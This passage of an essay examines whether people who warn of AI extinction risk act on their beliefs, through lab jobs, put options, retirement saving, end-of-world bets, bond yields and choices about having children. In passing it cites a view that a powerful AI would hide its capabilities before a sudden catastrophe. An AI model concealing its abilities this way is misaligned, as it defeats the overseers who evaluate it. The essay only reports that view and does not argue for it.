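Vance had a stronger argument about defensive tools, because a company can share those without waiting for a law. A program that finds security holes for a defender may also find them for an attacker, so a cautious lab might have reasons to restrict it. Still, a lab that asks for binding rules should already be doing the useful things that don't depend on its rivals.

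ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes President Trump as leading the opposition to tech leaders' calls for oversight. The White House later moved some way towards their position. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### Excuses that anyone could use

The biggest weakness of the defences is that almost any employee of almost any lab can use them. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares two plans that he thinks differ mainly in tone. In one, a patriotic entrepreneur wants America to win the race. In the other, a thoughtful lab accelerates to gain time for safety. The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. In the payoff table, too, B's staff could repeat A's defence word for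 word. If people at five labs each say that theirs is the most careful, at least four of those claims are false. An employee who relies on this defence should be able to say what would convince her that her lab is not the most careful.

Anthropic staff who own shares have a strong financial incentive to find the case for staying persuasive, which makes the answer harder to trust. The company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives a price of $98.85 on the last day of the month. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public.

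But the same incentive makes staying poor evidence of disbelief, because most people keep a very well-paid job whatever they think about AI. As an invented example, suppose 80% of warners are sincere, and 90% of the sincere ones stay, compared with 95% of the insincere ones. Learning that someone has stayed then lowers the chance that she is sincere only from 80% to 79%. Money may distort an employee's reasoning about whether to stay without changing what she thinks about the danger.

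The labs also helped start the race they cite. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired the lawyer Page Hedley as its policy and ethics adviser. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of labs might avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that AI researchers now justify their work by pointing to China, but gave a different reason when OpenAI began.

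This history counts more against founders than against recruits. A founder who says the race leaves him no choice omits his own part in creating it. Someone who joins in 2026 enters a race already under way and has to judge what her work will add to it.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics think people who warn about extinction have a commercial motive. Alexander lists several versions of this claim. Talk of danger might make the product sound powerful, or distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. It might also persuade governments to trust a few large companies with AI and ban everyone else. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

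In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public by exploiting old tales about intelligent machines and a myth of super-smart men who build what nobody else can understand. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender has a point, because a person can know how to train a model without knowing how likely it is to end civilization. That is a reason to give these warnings less weight, but it does not show that the people making them are selling something. Ball's claim about where the story came from is harder to defend, because he himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company.

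Some company leaders also warned about AI risk before they had anything to sell. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed strategy on AI risk with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, Amodei was an ordinary OpenAI employee. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that month that he hoped the growing number of organizations working on advanced AI could be made to cooperate on safety.

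Some early statements are weaker evidence. The supplement suggests that around 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders by saying that AI might end the world. Altman's 2015 warning, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, could have served that purpose. Amodei's 2013 conversation is much harder to explain as a sales pitch.

A company can still use a sincere belief to its own advantage. Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring its rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already carries out. Answering this complaint would take evidence that the company accepts costs or supports rules that would hurt it, which Amodei's statements from 2013 don't provide.

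### Better evidence than a job

Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta AI both signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Signing carried little risk for Anthropic staff, whose chief executive had also signed, so a signature is only modest evidence of what an individual believes. The letter does show that many insiders publicly wanted the option of a rule binding everyone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

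Delaying a model is a greater sacrifice for a company. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no chief executive calling for restraint had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

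That is better evidence than a speech, though it has other possible explanations. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights, the files that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. During that time, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that didn't fear human extinction might do much of this to protect its trade secrets.

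Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models would put AI beyond control, the waits would postpone disaster by 84 days. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. A sincere lab that feared losing the race might well adopt a short wait alone and ask for a longer one for everybody, but so might a lab that wanted credit for caution without giving up much. The 14-day wait therefore doesn't help much to distinguish the two. Extending it while rivals refused to follow would be better evidence of sincerity.

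Safety commitments are most informative when keeping them becomes inconvenient. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November it had begun working with them under an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Keeping the promise counts in its favour. Karpf doubts that the arrangement will restrain the company, because evaluators on much lower pay may end up applying for jobs there. He also quotes another critic who says Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. If Anthropic did so after an unwelcome report, that would be strong evidence against it. Amodei has also said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could test that promise more easily if he specified what would change his mind.

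A company's lobbying can show whether it wants rules or only protection. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei opposing any broad federal law that would prevent states from regulating AI more strictly. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. A company seeking regulatory capture would be more likely to want one weak national standard and a shield against lawsuits. These positions count against Karpf's claim that Amodei supports only regulation that helps Anthropic, although a large company can cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a small rival. Records of what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for in private would be better evidence than an essay.

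How a lab treats its internal critics also matters, because a company that feared a catastrophe would want to hear about its own mistakes. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. In a statement in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic acknowledged that it too had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, though it said it had never made vested equity depend on them. It said the terms conflicted with its mission, and that it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The original practice is some evidence against Anthropic, though its decision to correct it is some evidence in the company's favour.

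The wish to slow AI down extends well beyond the people who signed the letter. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, and a researcher who wants to slow down may strongly oppose stopping. Still, these researchers work in a field that prospers when AI advances, so the majority who favoured slowing or stopping were not simply giving the answer that suited their careers. A critic who thinks nobody can sincerely work on AI and want it to slow down would have to call that majority insincere too.

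## Investing, saving for retirement and betting

Economists tend to prefer a financial version of the argument, with the premise that someone who believed the warnings would bet against the stock market, stop saving for old age or borrow heavily. They prefer it because investments seem to be a better guide to a lab employee's beliefs than her job, which she may keep for reasons of salary, loyalty or strategy. Anyone with a brokerage account can trade on a forecast without permission, and the trade can pay off even if nobody else joins in.

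### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has made this version of the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, since at least October 2024. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he says he asks people who fear AI whether they are "short" the market, meaning that they stand to gain if prices fall. Many answer that nobody can short the apocalypse. Cowen thinks they could still profit from signs of deterioration beforehand, and that if they had no use for the money, they could send it to Somalia to relieve some suffering in the years that remained.

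In his August 2026 Marginal Revolution post, *Mistakes in financial economics*, he argues that someone who worries about AI should buy put options that are far "out of the money" and keep the rest of her savings in ordinary investments. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a fund that tracks the stock market trades at $100, and an investor pays 40 cents for the right to sell it at $60 within the next year. If the fund stays above $60, she never uses the right and loses her 40 cents. If it crashes to $20, she can buy at $20, sell at $60 and make $40, a hundred times what she paid. The option is out of the money because the agreed price is below today's price, which also makes it cheap.

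Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options, and treating the money as a mistaken insurance policy if the fear proves wrong. He expects the objection that dead people cannot collect, and replies that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, would pass through a stage of great alarm when the holder could cash in. Since few of the worriers buy puts, he suspects they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all", which is step 4 of the charge.

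The 2024 post also describes a conference in Berkeley where several people told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a powerful AI would hide what it could do. He replied that if prices never fall in advance, no further evidence or reflection will persuade another investor, so these people are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. He asks why they should be convinced now if twenty more years of argument would convince nobody else.

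Arguments can move prices. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* names a widely read post by Citrini Research as one catalyst for a sell-off in early 2026. The post described how AI might destroy the business of established companies, which gives their shareholders a reason to sell. Fear of extinction gives them much less reason, because cash would be as useless as shares if everyone died, so people can become convinced of the danger without prices falling. Anthropic's shares rose in the month it listed, despite its chief executive's warnings. Cowen's argument works against someone who says that fear will spread and that it will lower share prices, but most of the people he is challenging don't hold the second view.

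### Expecting a boom first

The science journalist Tom Chivers, whose reply Cowen quotes, says his median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would be a terrible idea. He also sees an unlikely but real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless because he couldn't use the winnings.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he did not. Some recommend out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which, unlike Cowen's puts, pay off if the market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it may then kill everyone, but only the first claim matters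 much to an investor. The opposite view, financially, is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that their portfolios look so much like those of AI enthusiasts.

Cowen's answer is that long positions are "easy bets", because shares tend to earn a normal return even when the buyer's theory is wrong. That description fits index funds, which millions of people hold without any view on AI, better than it fits the call options, which expire worthless if no boom arrives. Someone who buys the options every year is putting money behind her belief that AI will be powerful, but the purchase doesn't show that she thinks AI is dangerous, because an enthusiast who expects no danger would make the same trade.

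A standard portfolio model partly supports Chivers and Yglesias. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces a post from the blog Model Thinking, in which an investor divides her money between a safe bond, an AI share and another share. A higher chance of extinction makes her spend more and save less, but doesn't change how she divides her savings, because extinction would wipe out all three assets. However, the model assumes that returns behave the same way every year, which rules out the crash before extinction that Cowen has in mind.

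AI shares may serve as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from a human economist's outline, models investors who fear that AI will shift their income to the owners of private AI companies. They cannot invest in those companies, so they buy listed AI shares, which would rise as their incomes fell. A put option on the stock market would expire worthless in that scenario. The risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable in the model, since the investors would not be alive to benefit from it.

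### What money is worth before the end

Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when the same money is worth more to her in some outcomes than in others. A homeowner may sensibly pay $1,000 a year for fire insurance that pays out $700 a year on average, because a dollar is worth more to her after a fire. A dollar that arrives after she has died is worth nothing to her, so she should pay nothing for a bet that pays out only then, even if she is certain to win. The amount she will pay for a bet therefore depends on how likely she thinks the outcome is and on how much she would value the money if that outcome occurred.

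The same reasoning applies to Cowen's put. Let d be the yearly chance of doom, f the chance that prices fall first and leave time to spend the gains, m how many times more a dollar is worth then than now, and k the price of the put as a share of its payout. Buying is worthwhile when

d × f × m > k

Suppose someone who warns about AI risk estimates d at 1% and f at 20%. Her chance of a payout in any year is 0.2%. If the put costs 1% of what it pays, like the one above, she gets back 20 cents on average for each dollar she spends. She should buy it only if money would be worth more than five times as much to her in the crash as it is today.

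The next table keeps d and k at 1% and varies f.

| Chance that prices fall first, with time to spend | Yearly chance of a payout | How many times more money must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 20 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2 |
| 80% | 0.8% | 1.25 |

Cowen's remark about "almost all" bad scenarios puts him near the bottom of the table, while the people he met in Berkeley belong near the top. They could agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone and still disagree about whether to buy the put. Learning that someone who warns about AI risk owns no puts therefore tells us mostly about f, which reflects how suddenly she thinks the end would come.

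Her choice of f has to fit her other claims, though. If she tells audiences that smaller disasters will probably come first and alarm everyone, she should expect investors to notice, and Cowen can fairly ask why she isn't insured. People with high estimates of the risk also have a harder time answering him. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 7% a year, with the same f of 20%, expects a payout in 1.4% of years and should buy the put even if a dollar is worth no more in the crash than now.

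If each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, a dollar is worth five times as much to her once her spending has fallen by 80%. Chen assumes that people are more averse to risk than that, and on his assumption a fall of about a third is enough, which could happen if a crash cost her her job. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the catastrophe would compare the put with a donation. Her $5,000 would buy a 0.2% chance of $500,000, worth $1,000 on average, so giving the $5,000 to safety research today is better unless a dollar given during the crash would do five times as much good as one given now. It might well do less, because there would be so little time to use it.

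Puts also pay out in ordinary crashes, so owning one is even weaker evidence of what someone believes about AI. An investor who thinks AI is overhyped might own the same put as someone who thinks it will kill him. Suppose recessions and burst bubbles would trigger the put in this example in 0.7% of years. Someone with no fear of AI would then expect to get back 70 cents for each dollar, and the warner 90 cents. Both would lose money on average but might buy the put anyway for protection.

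Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, suggests betting instead on policies that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. The warner would win in the futures where she has the best chance of living to spend the money. This makes good use of state-dependent utility, but it would be hard to learn much from such bets. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a moratorium passes, with all payments made at the end, and everyone thinks the moratorium has a 20% chance of passing. Someone without fears about AI would pay up to $20. A warner who expects a 95% chance of surviving with the moratorium and 80% without it would pay up to about $23. An observer would probably conclude from the extra $3 that she thought the moratorium slightly more likely to pass.

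### How much a believer should save

Few people trade options, but most workers have to decide how much to save for retirement. Critics say that someone who expects AI to kill everyone would save nothing.

To see how much a given risk should matter, it helps to turn it into a yearly rate. If P is the risk over ten years and the danger is constant, the rate is −ln(1 − P) ÷ 10. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and a 50% risk about 6.9%. (These rates apply continuously. The chance of catastrophe within a single year is slightly lower, at 6.7% in the second case.)

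Now imagine a woman who earns money in one period of her life and lives on her savings in the next. She reaches the second period with probability s. Her utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, and apart from the risk of dying she cares about both periods equally. She then chooses her savings to maximize

ln(spending now) + s × ln(spending later)

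The best share to save is s ÷ (1 + s). It doesn't depend on the interest rate, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means she needs to save less, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly.

| Risk of doom over ten years | Share saved if old age is ten years away | Share saved if old age is thirty years away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 42.2% |
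| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

The last column assumes that the danger continues at the same rate for thirty years. Someone who warns about AI risk but thinks the danger will either materialize or pass within the next decade should use the middle column, even if she is young.

At a 10% risk, close to the figure Hubinger gave, a believer ten years from retirement should save 47.4%, compared with 50% for a non-believer. People's savings differ by far more than that for other reasons, such as rent and children, so a critic could not tell the two apart from their bank statements. At a 50% risk, the gap is large enough to see. But even someone 95% sure of dying would still save about 5%, because in this model a penniless old age is the worst possible outcome.

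Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. (A 401(k) is an American retirement account that workers hold through their employer.) Asked on a podcast whether there was a more than 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, Soares said it looked that way to him. He also said that he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it.

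A 50% risk alone doesn't justify saving nothing, so Soares must have something else to rely on if he survives. In the model, a person who has W to spend now and can count on B in old age from other sources should save nothing once B is at least s × W, where s is her chance of reaching old age. With a 50% chance, she needs half of what she has now. With a 12.5% chance, which the same risk implies over thirty years, she needs an eighth. The old Google account and a state pension might cover that. He might also expect a world that survives superintelligence to be so rich that savings hardly matter, or plan to start saving again if the danger passes. Any of these would make his choice reasonable, as would believing that his money does more good now.

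His decision is better evidence of belief than a speech, because he will bear the cost if he is wrong. He has already borne part of it, since he is still alive after a decade without saving. Many people save nothing for reasons unrelated to AI, but this is less common among former Google engineers. By the same reasoning, critics would have some reason to doubt someone who warned of a 50% risk but paid the maximum into her pension every year. She might still have a good explanation, such as an employer who matched her contributions.

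Critics are right that expectations of death generally affect saving. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews the evidence. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is less evidence on dangers that everyone shares. One comparison of 19 countries in the 1980s found a suggestive link between greater fear of nuclear war and lower saving. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% still expects to need her pension, so she has less reason to change her plans than someone whose gene test makes her nearly certain of serious illness.

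### Bets on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while biological humans are still living on its surface. Payment in advance lets the pessimist use money that he could not collect after the world ended.

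Doubling $100 in thirteen years takes a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan describes the arrangement as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. There is hardly any difference, so if Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 3% above inflation, that would have been the better choice however likely he thought doom was. Caplan's side of the bet is no better evidence of what he believed. A government bond would also be worthless after extinction, so a safe 5.5% beats a bond paying 2% whatever chance he gives to the end of the world. He said he would have taken the same odds on the world ending for any reason, because he couldn't collect in any case.

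If Yudkowsky had no cheaper way to borrow and valued a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, he should have accepted the bet only if he thought doom by 2030 was more than 50% likely. But he wrote under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one. It amused him to use both records in humanity's favour by getting Caplan to bet on survival, and that was enough reason to make a $100 bet.

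Lermen objects on practical grounds that the pessimist has only a short time to enjoy the money, and that the optimist has no reason to expect him to keep enough to repay it. If the pessimist sets aside the $200 to make sure he can repay, he has tied up twice what he received and is worse off than if he had never bet.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announces that he has found a second taker, Greg Colbourn, whom he has paid $250 in return for $500 after inflation if the world survives until 2030. That is a loan at about 19% a year or more, which few people would take for the money. Colbourn had already agreed to a larger bet in 2024, when another opponent paid €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI and Colbourn promised to repay double at the end of 2027. He said then that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. That is evidence of his sincerity, but the odds he accepted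 are a bad guide to how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because he was also buying publicity.

Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, and that anyone who took the view seriously obviously would. In the savings model, suppose someone expects to earn as much in the second period, ten years away, as in the first. With a 10% risk of doom, she gains by borrowing only if the interest rate is below about 1.1% a year after inflation, and ordinary personal loans cost far more. With a 50% risk, she gains at any rate below about 7.2%. Caplan's inference therefore fails for people like Hubinger. It has some force against people like Soares, provided that they can get such a loan, can delay repaying it, and would rather spend the money on pleasure than on preventing the disaster.

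Bets work better when somebody will be around to settle them. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, Caplan finds it plausible that the world has met at least one of the tests of dramatic change they agreed on. One test concerns the true size of world output, whatever the official figures are. Karnofsky hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad, and the bet doesn't require him to. The bet can show how strongly each man believes in large economic change but, unlike the offers to Harold Camping's followers, it doesn't test belief in the end of the world.

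### Interest rates as evidence

One person's portfolio is noisy evidence of what they believe, but the bond market combines the choices of millions of investors. If those choices showed that investors gave almost no weight to an AI catastrophe, that would be a better argument than step 5, because it would rely on the judgement of people who lose money when they are wrong rather than on one speaker's lapses.

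In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued from interest rates that investors did not expect powerful AI soon. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest if investors expected either outcome. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and they concluded that either powerful AI was a long way off or investors were badly mistaken.

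Their later paper uses a textbook formula:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With σ at 1 and both ρ and g at 1%, r is 2%. If AI raised g to 30%, r would be 31%. Extinction risk adds directly to ρ. If all investors put the risk at 10% over ten years, r would rise to about 3.05%, and if they put it at 50%, r would rise to about 8.9%.

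Real interest rates are therefore better evidence about extreme views than about moderate ones. A real rate of 2% is hard to reconcile with a general expectation of explosive growth or probable extinction within ten years. But a difference of one percentage point could easily have another cause. In Chow and colleagues' regressions, changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Uncertainty also pushes the rate down, because people save more when they can't tell how rich they will be. In a fuller version of the formula, a rise in the standard deviation of growth from zero to about 14.5 percentage points would cancel the whole effect of a 10% risk.

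The inference also assumes that somebody who disagreed with the market could profit by correcting it. An investor who thought rates were too low could sell long-term bonds and wait. She would profit if others came to share her fear, but would get nothing if the catastrophe arrived first. Cowen's put has the same problem. A few well-informed pessimists might therefore leave prices almost unchanged. In March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

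The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took these releases as signs that either extreme was getting closer, long-term yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner.

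Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, covered the first version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title with "No". In the paper's simplest economic model, the average AI release lowered either investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points, or their expected growth in consumption. But the new version concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because prices with no direct connection to AI move when an AI model comes out.

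If the releases reassured investors about extinction, thirty of them at 0.098 percentage points each would have lowered investors' estimate of its yearly probability by 2.9 points in total. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, that estimate would have had to be at least 2.9% when ChatGPT came out, or about a quarter over ten years. It is hard to believe that bond traders were so worried in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also compare ordinary bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same date. Both would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price, but that price moved too.

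It is also uncertain whether AI progress in general lowers yields. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, leaving almost no effect overall. He found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forward the forecast date for general AI and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. Both studies cover few events and assume that companies don't time their releases around other market news.

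Economists have since proposed several reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, starts from the same puzzle, and related work by Kung suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The gains might also go mainly to shareholders, while bondholders expect to be poorer and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose model also includes different kinds of household. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If he is right, low rates are compatible with an enormous boom, and investors who expected both a boom and some risk of extinction might leave rates roughly where they are now.

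## Having children and living an ordinary life

Critics see having children as a harder test of belief than how people invest, because parents cannot reverse their decision as investors can by selling their shares. They assume that nobody who expected extinction would have a child.

Two arguments could support this premise. The first is about the child, and assumes that an early death is nearly certain and that a short life is worse than no life at all. The second is about everyone else, and assumes that the parent would otherwise spend her time reducing the risk and would be good at it. Someone who warns about AI risk can have a child without contradicting herself if she rejects at least one assumption in each argument.

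### How long the child could expect to live

A few people who warn about AI think extinction is nearly certain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%. Other well-known estimates are far lower. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Hinton has said 10% to 20%, while admitting that anyone who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess".

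Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone during a child's first ten years. If it happens, she dies at five on average, and otherwise she lives to 80. Her expected life is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 80 = 72.5 years

At a 50% risk, the child's life expectancy is 42.5 years. Hinton's estimate covers a longer period, three decades according to Fortune (2026). If a 20% risk were spread evenly over 30 years, her life expectancy would be 67 years. If a figure like Yampolskiy's applied to her first ten years, it would be about five years.

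These calculations assume that the danger ends with the period. If it continued at the same rate for the child's whole life, the outlook would be much worse, as the last column shows.

| Risk over ten years | Expected life if the danger then passes | Expected life if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5 years | 54 years |
| 50% | 42.5 years | 14 years |

A parent who puts the risk at 10% can have a child without holding unusual views about short lives. She expects her child to live most of a normal lifespan, with a 90% chance of reaching age ten. If the risk is 50% every decade indefinitely, the child has only a 29% chance of reaching 18, and the parent has to decide whether a short life is worth living.

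For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up. Parents usually lacked reliable contraception, so their having children is weak evidence of what they thought of those odds. But hardly anyone today believes those parents wronged their children by having them.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some people fear outcomes worse than death, such as an AI that keeps humans alive and makes them suffer. Even a tiny chance of this can outweigh everything else. A woman who gives it one chance in a thousand, and thinks avoiding it would be worth giving up 50,000 years of good life, would subtract 50 years from the child's expected 72.5. If she thought it twice as bad, the total would fall below zero. People who worry about AI disagree about how likely such outcomes are, and nobody has a reliable way to decide how many years of good life it would be worth giving up to avoid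 them. A very good outcome would raise the total, because a child who grew up after AI had cured most diseases might live well beyond 80.

Another objection is that having a child who is expected to die young wrongs the child, however happy she is. Parents whose daughter dies of cancer at ten have done nothing wrong, since they could not have known, but a couple who knew in advance and had her anyway seem to be in a different position. Defenders of having children reply that this particular child could never have had a longer life, and that most ten-year-olds would prefer their ten years to nothing. They add that in an extinction her friends would die when she did, so she would not miss a future that they enjoyed.

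The reply works well against the claim that the parents harmed their child, but less well if they could have waited to have one. A woman of 25 who expects the danger to arrive or pass within a decade could wait until 35, and if the danger had passed, her child would probably live a long time. A woman of 40 usually cannot wait that long. Two people who warn about AI risk and have the same forecast may therefore make opposite decisions because of their ages, and a critic who sees only the decisions would wrongly infer that their beliefs differ.

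### Warners who have children and warners who don't

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that if companies built general AI soon, it would very probably destroy everything of value. In 2023 he advised worried readers that it still made sense to have children. He would rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children improve the world even if the world then ends. He made an exception for the very few people who are uniquely placed to reduce the danger.

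Mowshowitz accepts that when somebody says the world will definitely end soon, others should check whether that person acts accordingly. But he thinks the same check becomes a "gotcha" when the claim is only that the world might end, at a time nobody can predict. He warned readers that satisfying people who ask why they haven't burned their bridges is a really bad reason to burn them.

Others who share his fears have made the same choice. On LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, someone asked whether AI was coming too soon for it to be right to have children, and whether childhood could be joyful without hope for the future. An employee of MIRI, who belonged to a group with some of the bleakest forecasts about AI, answered that they were having a child that year and offered this as an example of acting on what one says. Several parents said that young children enjoy the present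 and hardly think about the future. One described a four-year-old who learned how the dinosaurs died and then occasionally looked out of the window for an asteroid, without seeming upset.

Julia Wise, a community liaison in the effective altruism movement, considered whether to have children despite the risk from AI in a 2024 essay, *Raising children on the eve of AI*. A friend's parents had asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child when nuclear war might come, and he said yes. When Wise and her husband asked their own older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans did not last much longer. Children who are enjoying life are not neutral judges, but it is hard to think of anyone better placed to answer. Wise said her reasoning assumed the worst case was death, and that people undecided about having children should think harder than she had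 about fates worse than death.

Some people who warn about AI risk have decided against having children, or against having more. One parent on LessWrong had no second child because his estimate of the chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%. Another person wanted children but did not want them to die young, and said that the decision had nothing to do with a career. A third thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, and mourned the family he did not expect to raise.

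Another participant told this third man that he had a better than 90% chance of raising children in a fairly normal way, so he could have a family but did not want one. This first sounded like a disagreement about what makes parenthood worthwhile, but when others pressed the point, the participant put the chance of extinction within 20 years far below 1%. Critics who apply the bridge premise can make a similar mistake when they judge a warner's choice by their own forecast instead of the warner's.

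Childlessness is also an unreliable sign of belief in AI risk. One person on the forum had no children because they were too busy for a family and could not afford childcare, though they saw nothing wrong with having a child who might die at ten or twenty. An outsider might well assume that this person was childless because of their beliefs about AI.

### The parent's time

The second argument for the bridge premise applies to far fewer people but implies greater obligations for them. The hypothetical safety researcher from the discussion of lab work lowers the chance of catastrophe by four in a million more than her replacement would. If having a child reduced that contribution by a tenth, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 0.4 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 3,200 deaths on average.

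Mowshowitz doubts that the loss would be so large for most people, because anyone can do only so much creative work in a day. He also thinks that children give their parents something to protect. Wise is sceptical that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive, but she thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat forgoing children as a mark of dedication.

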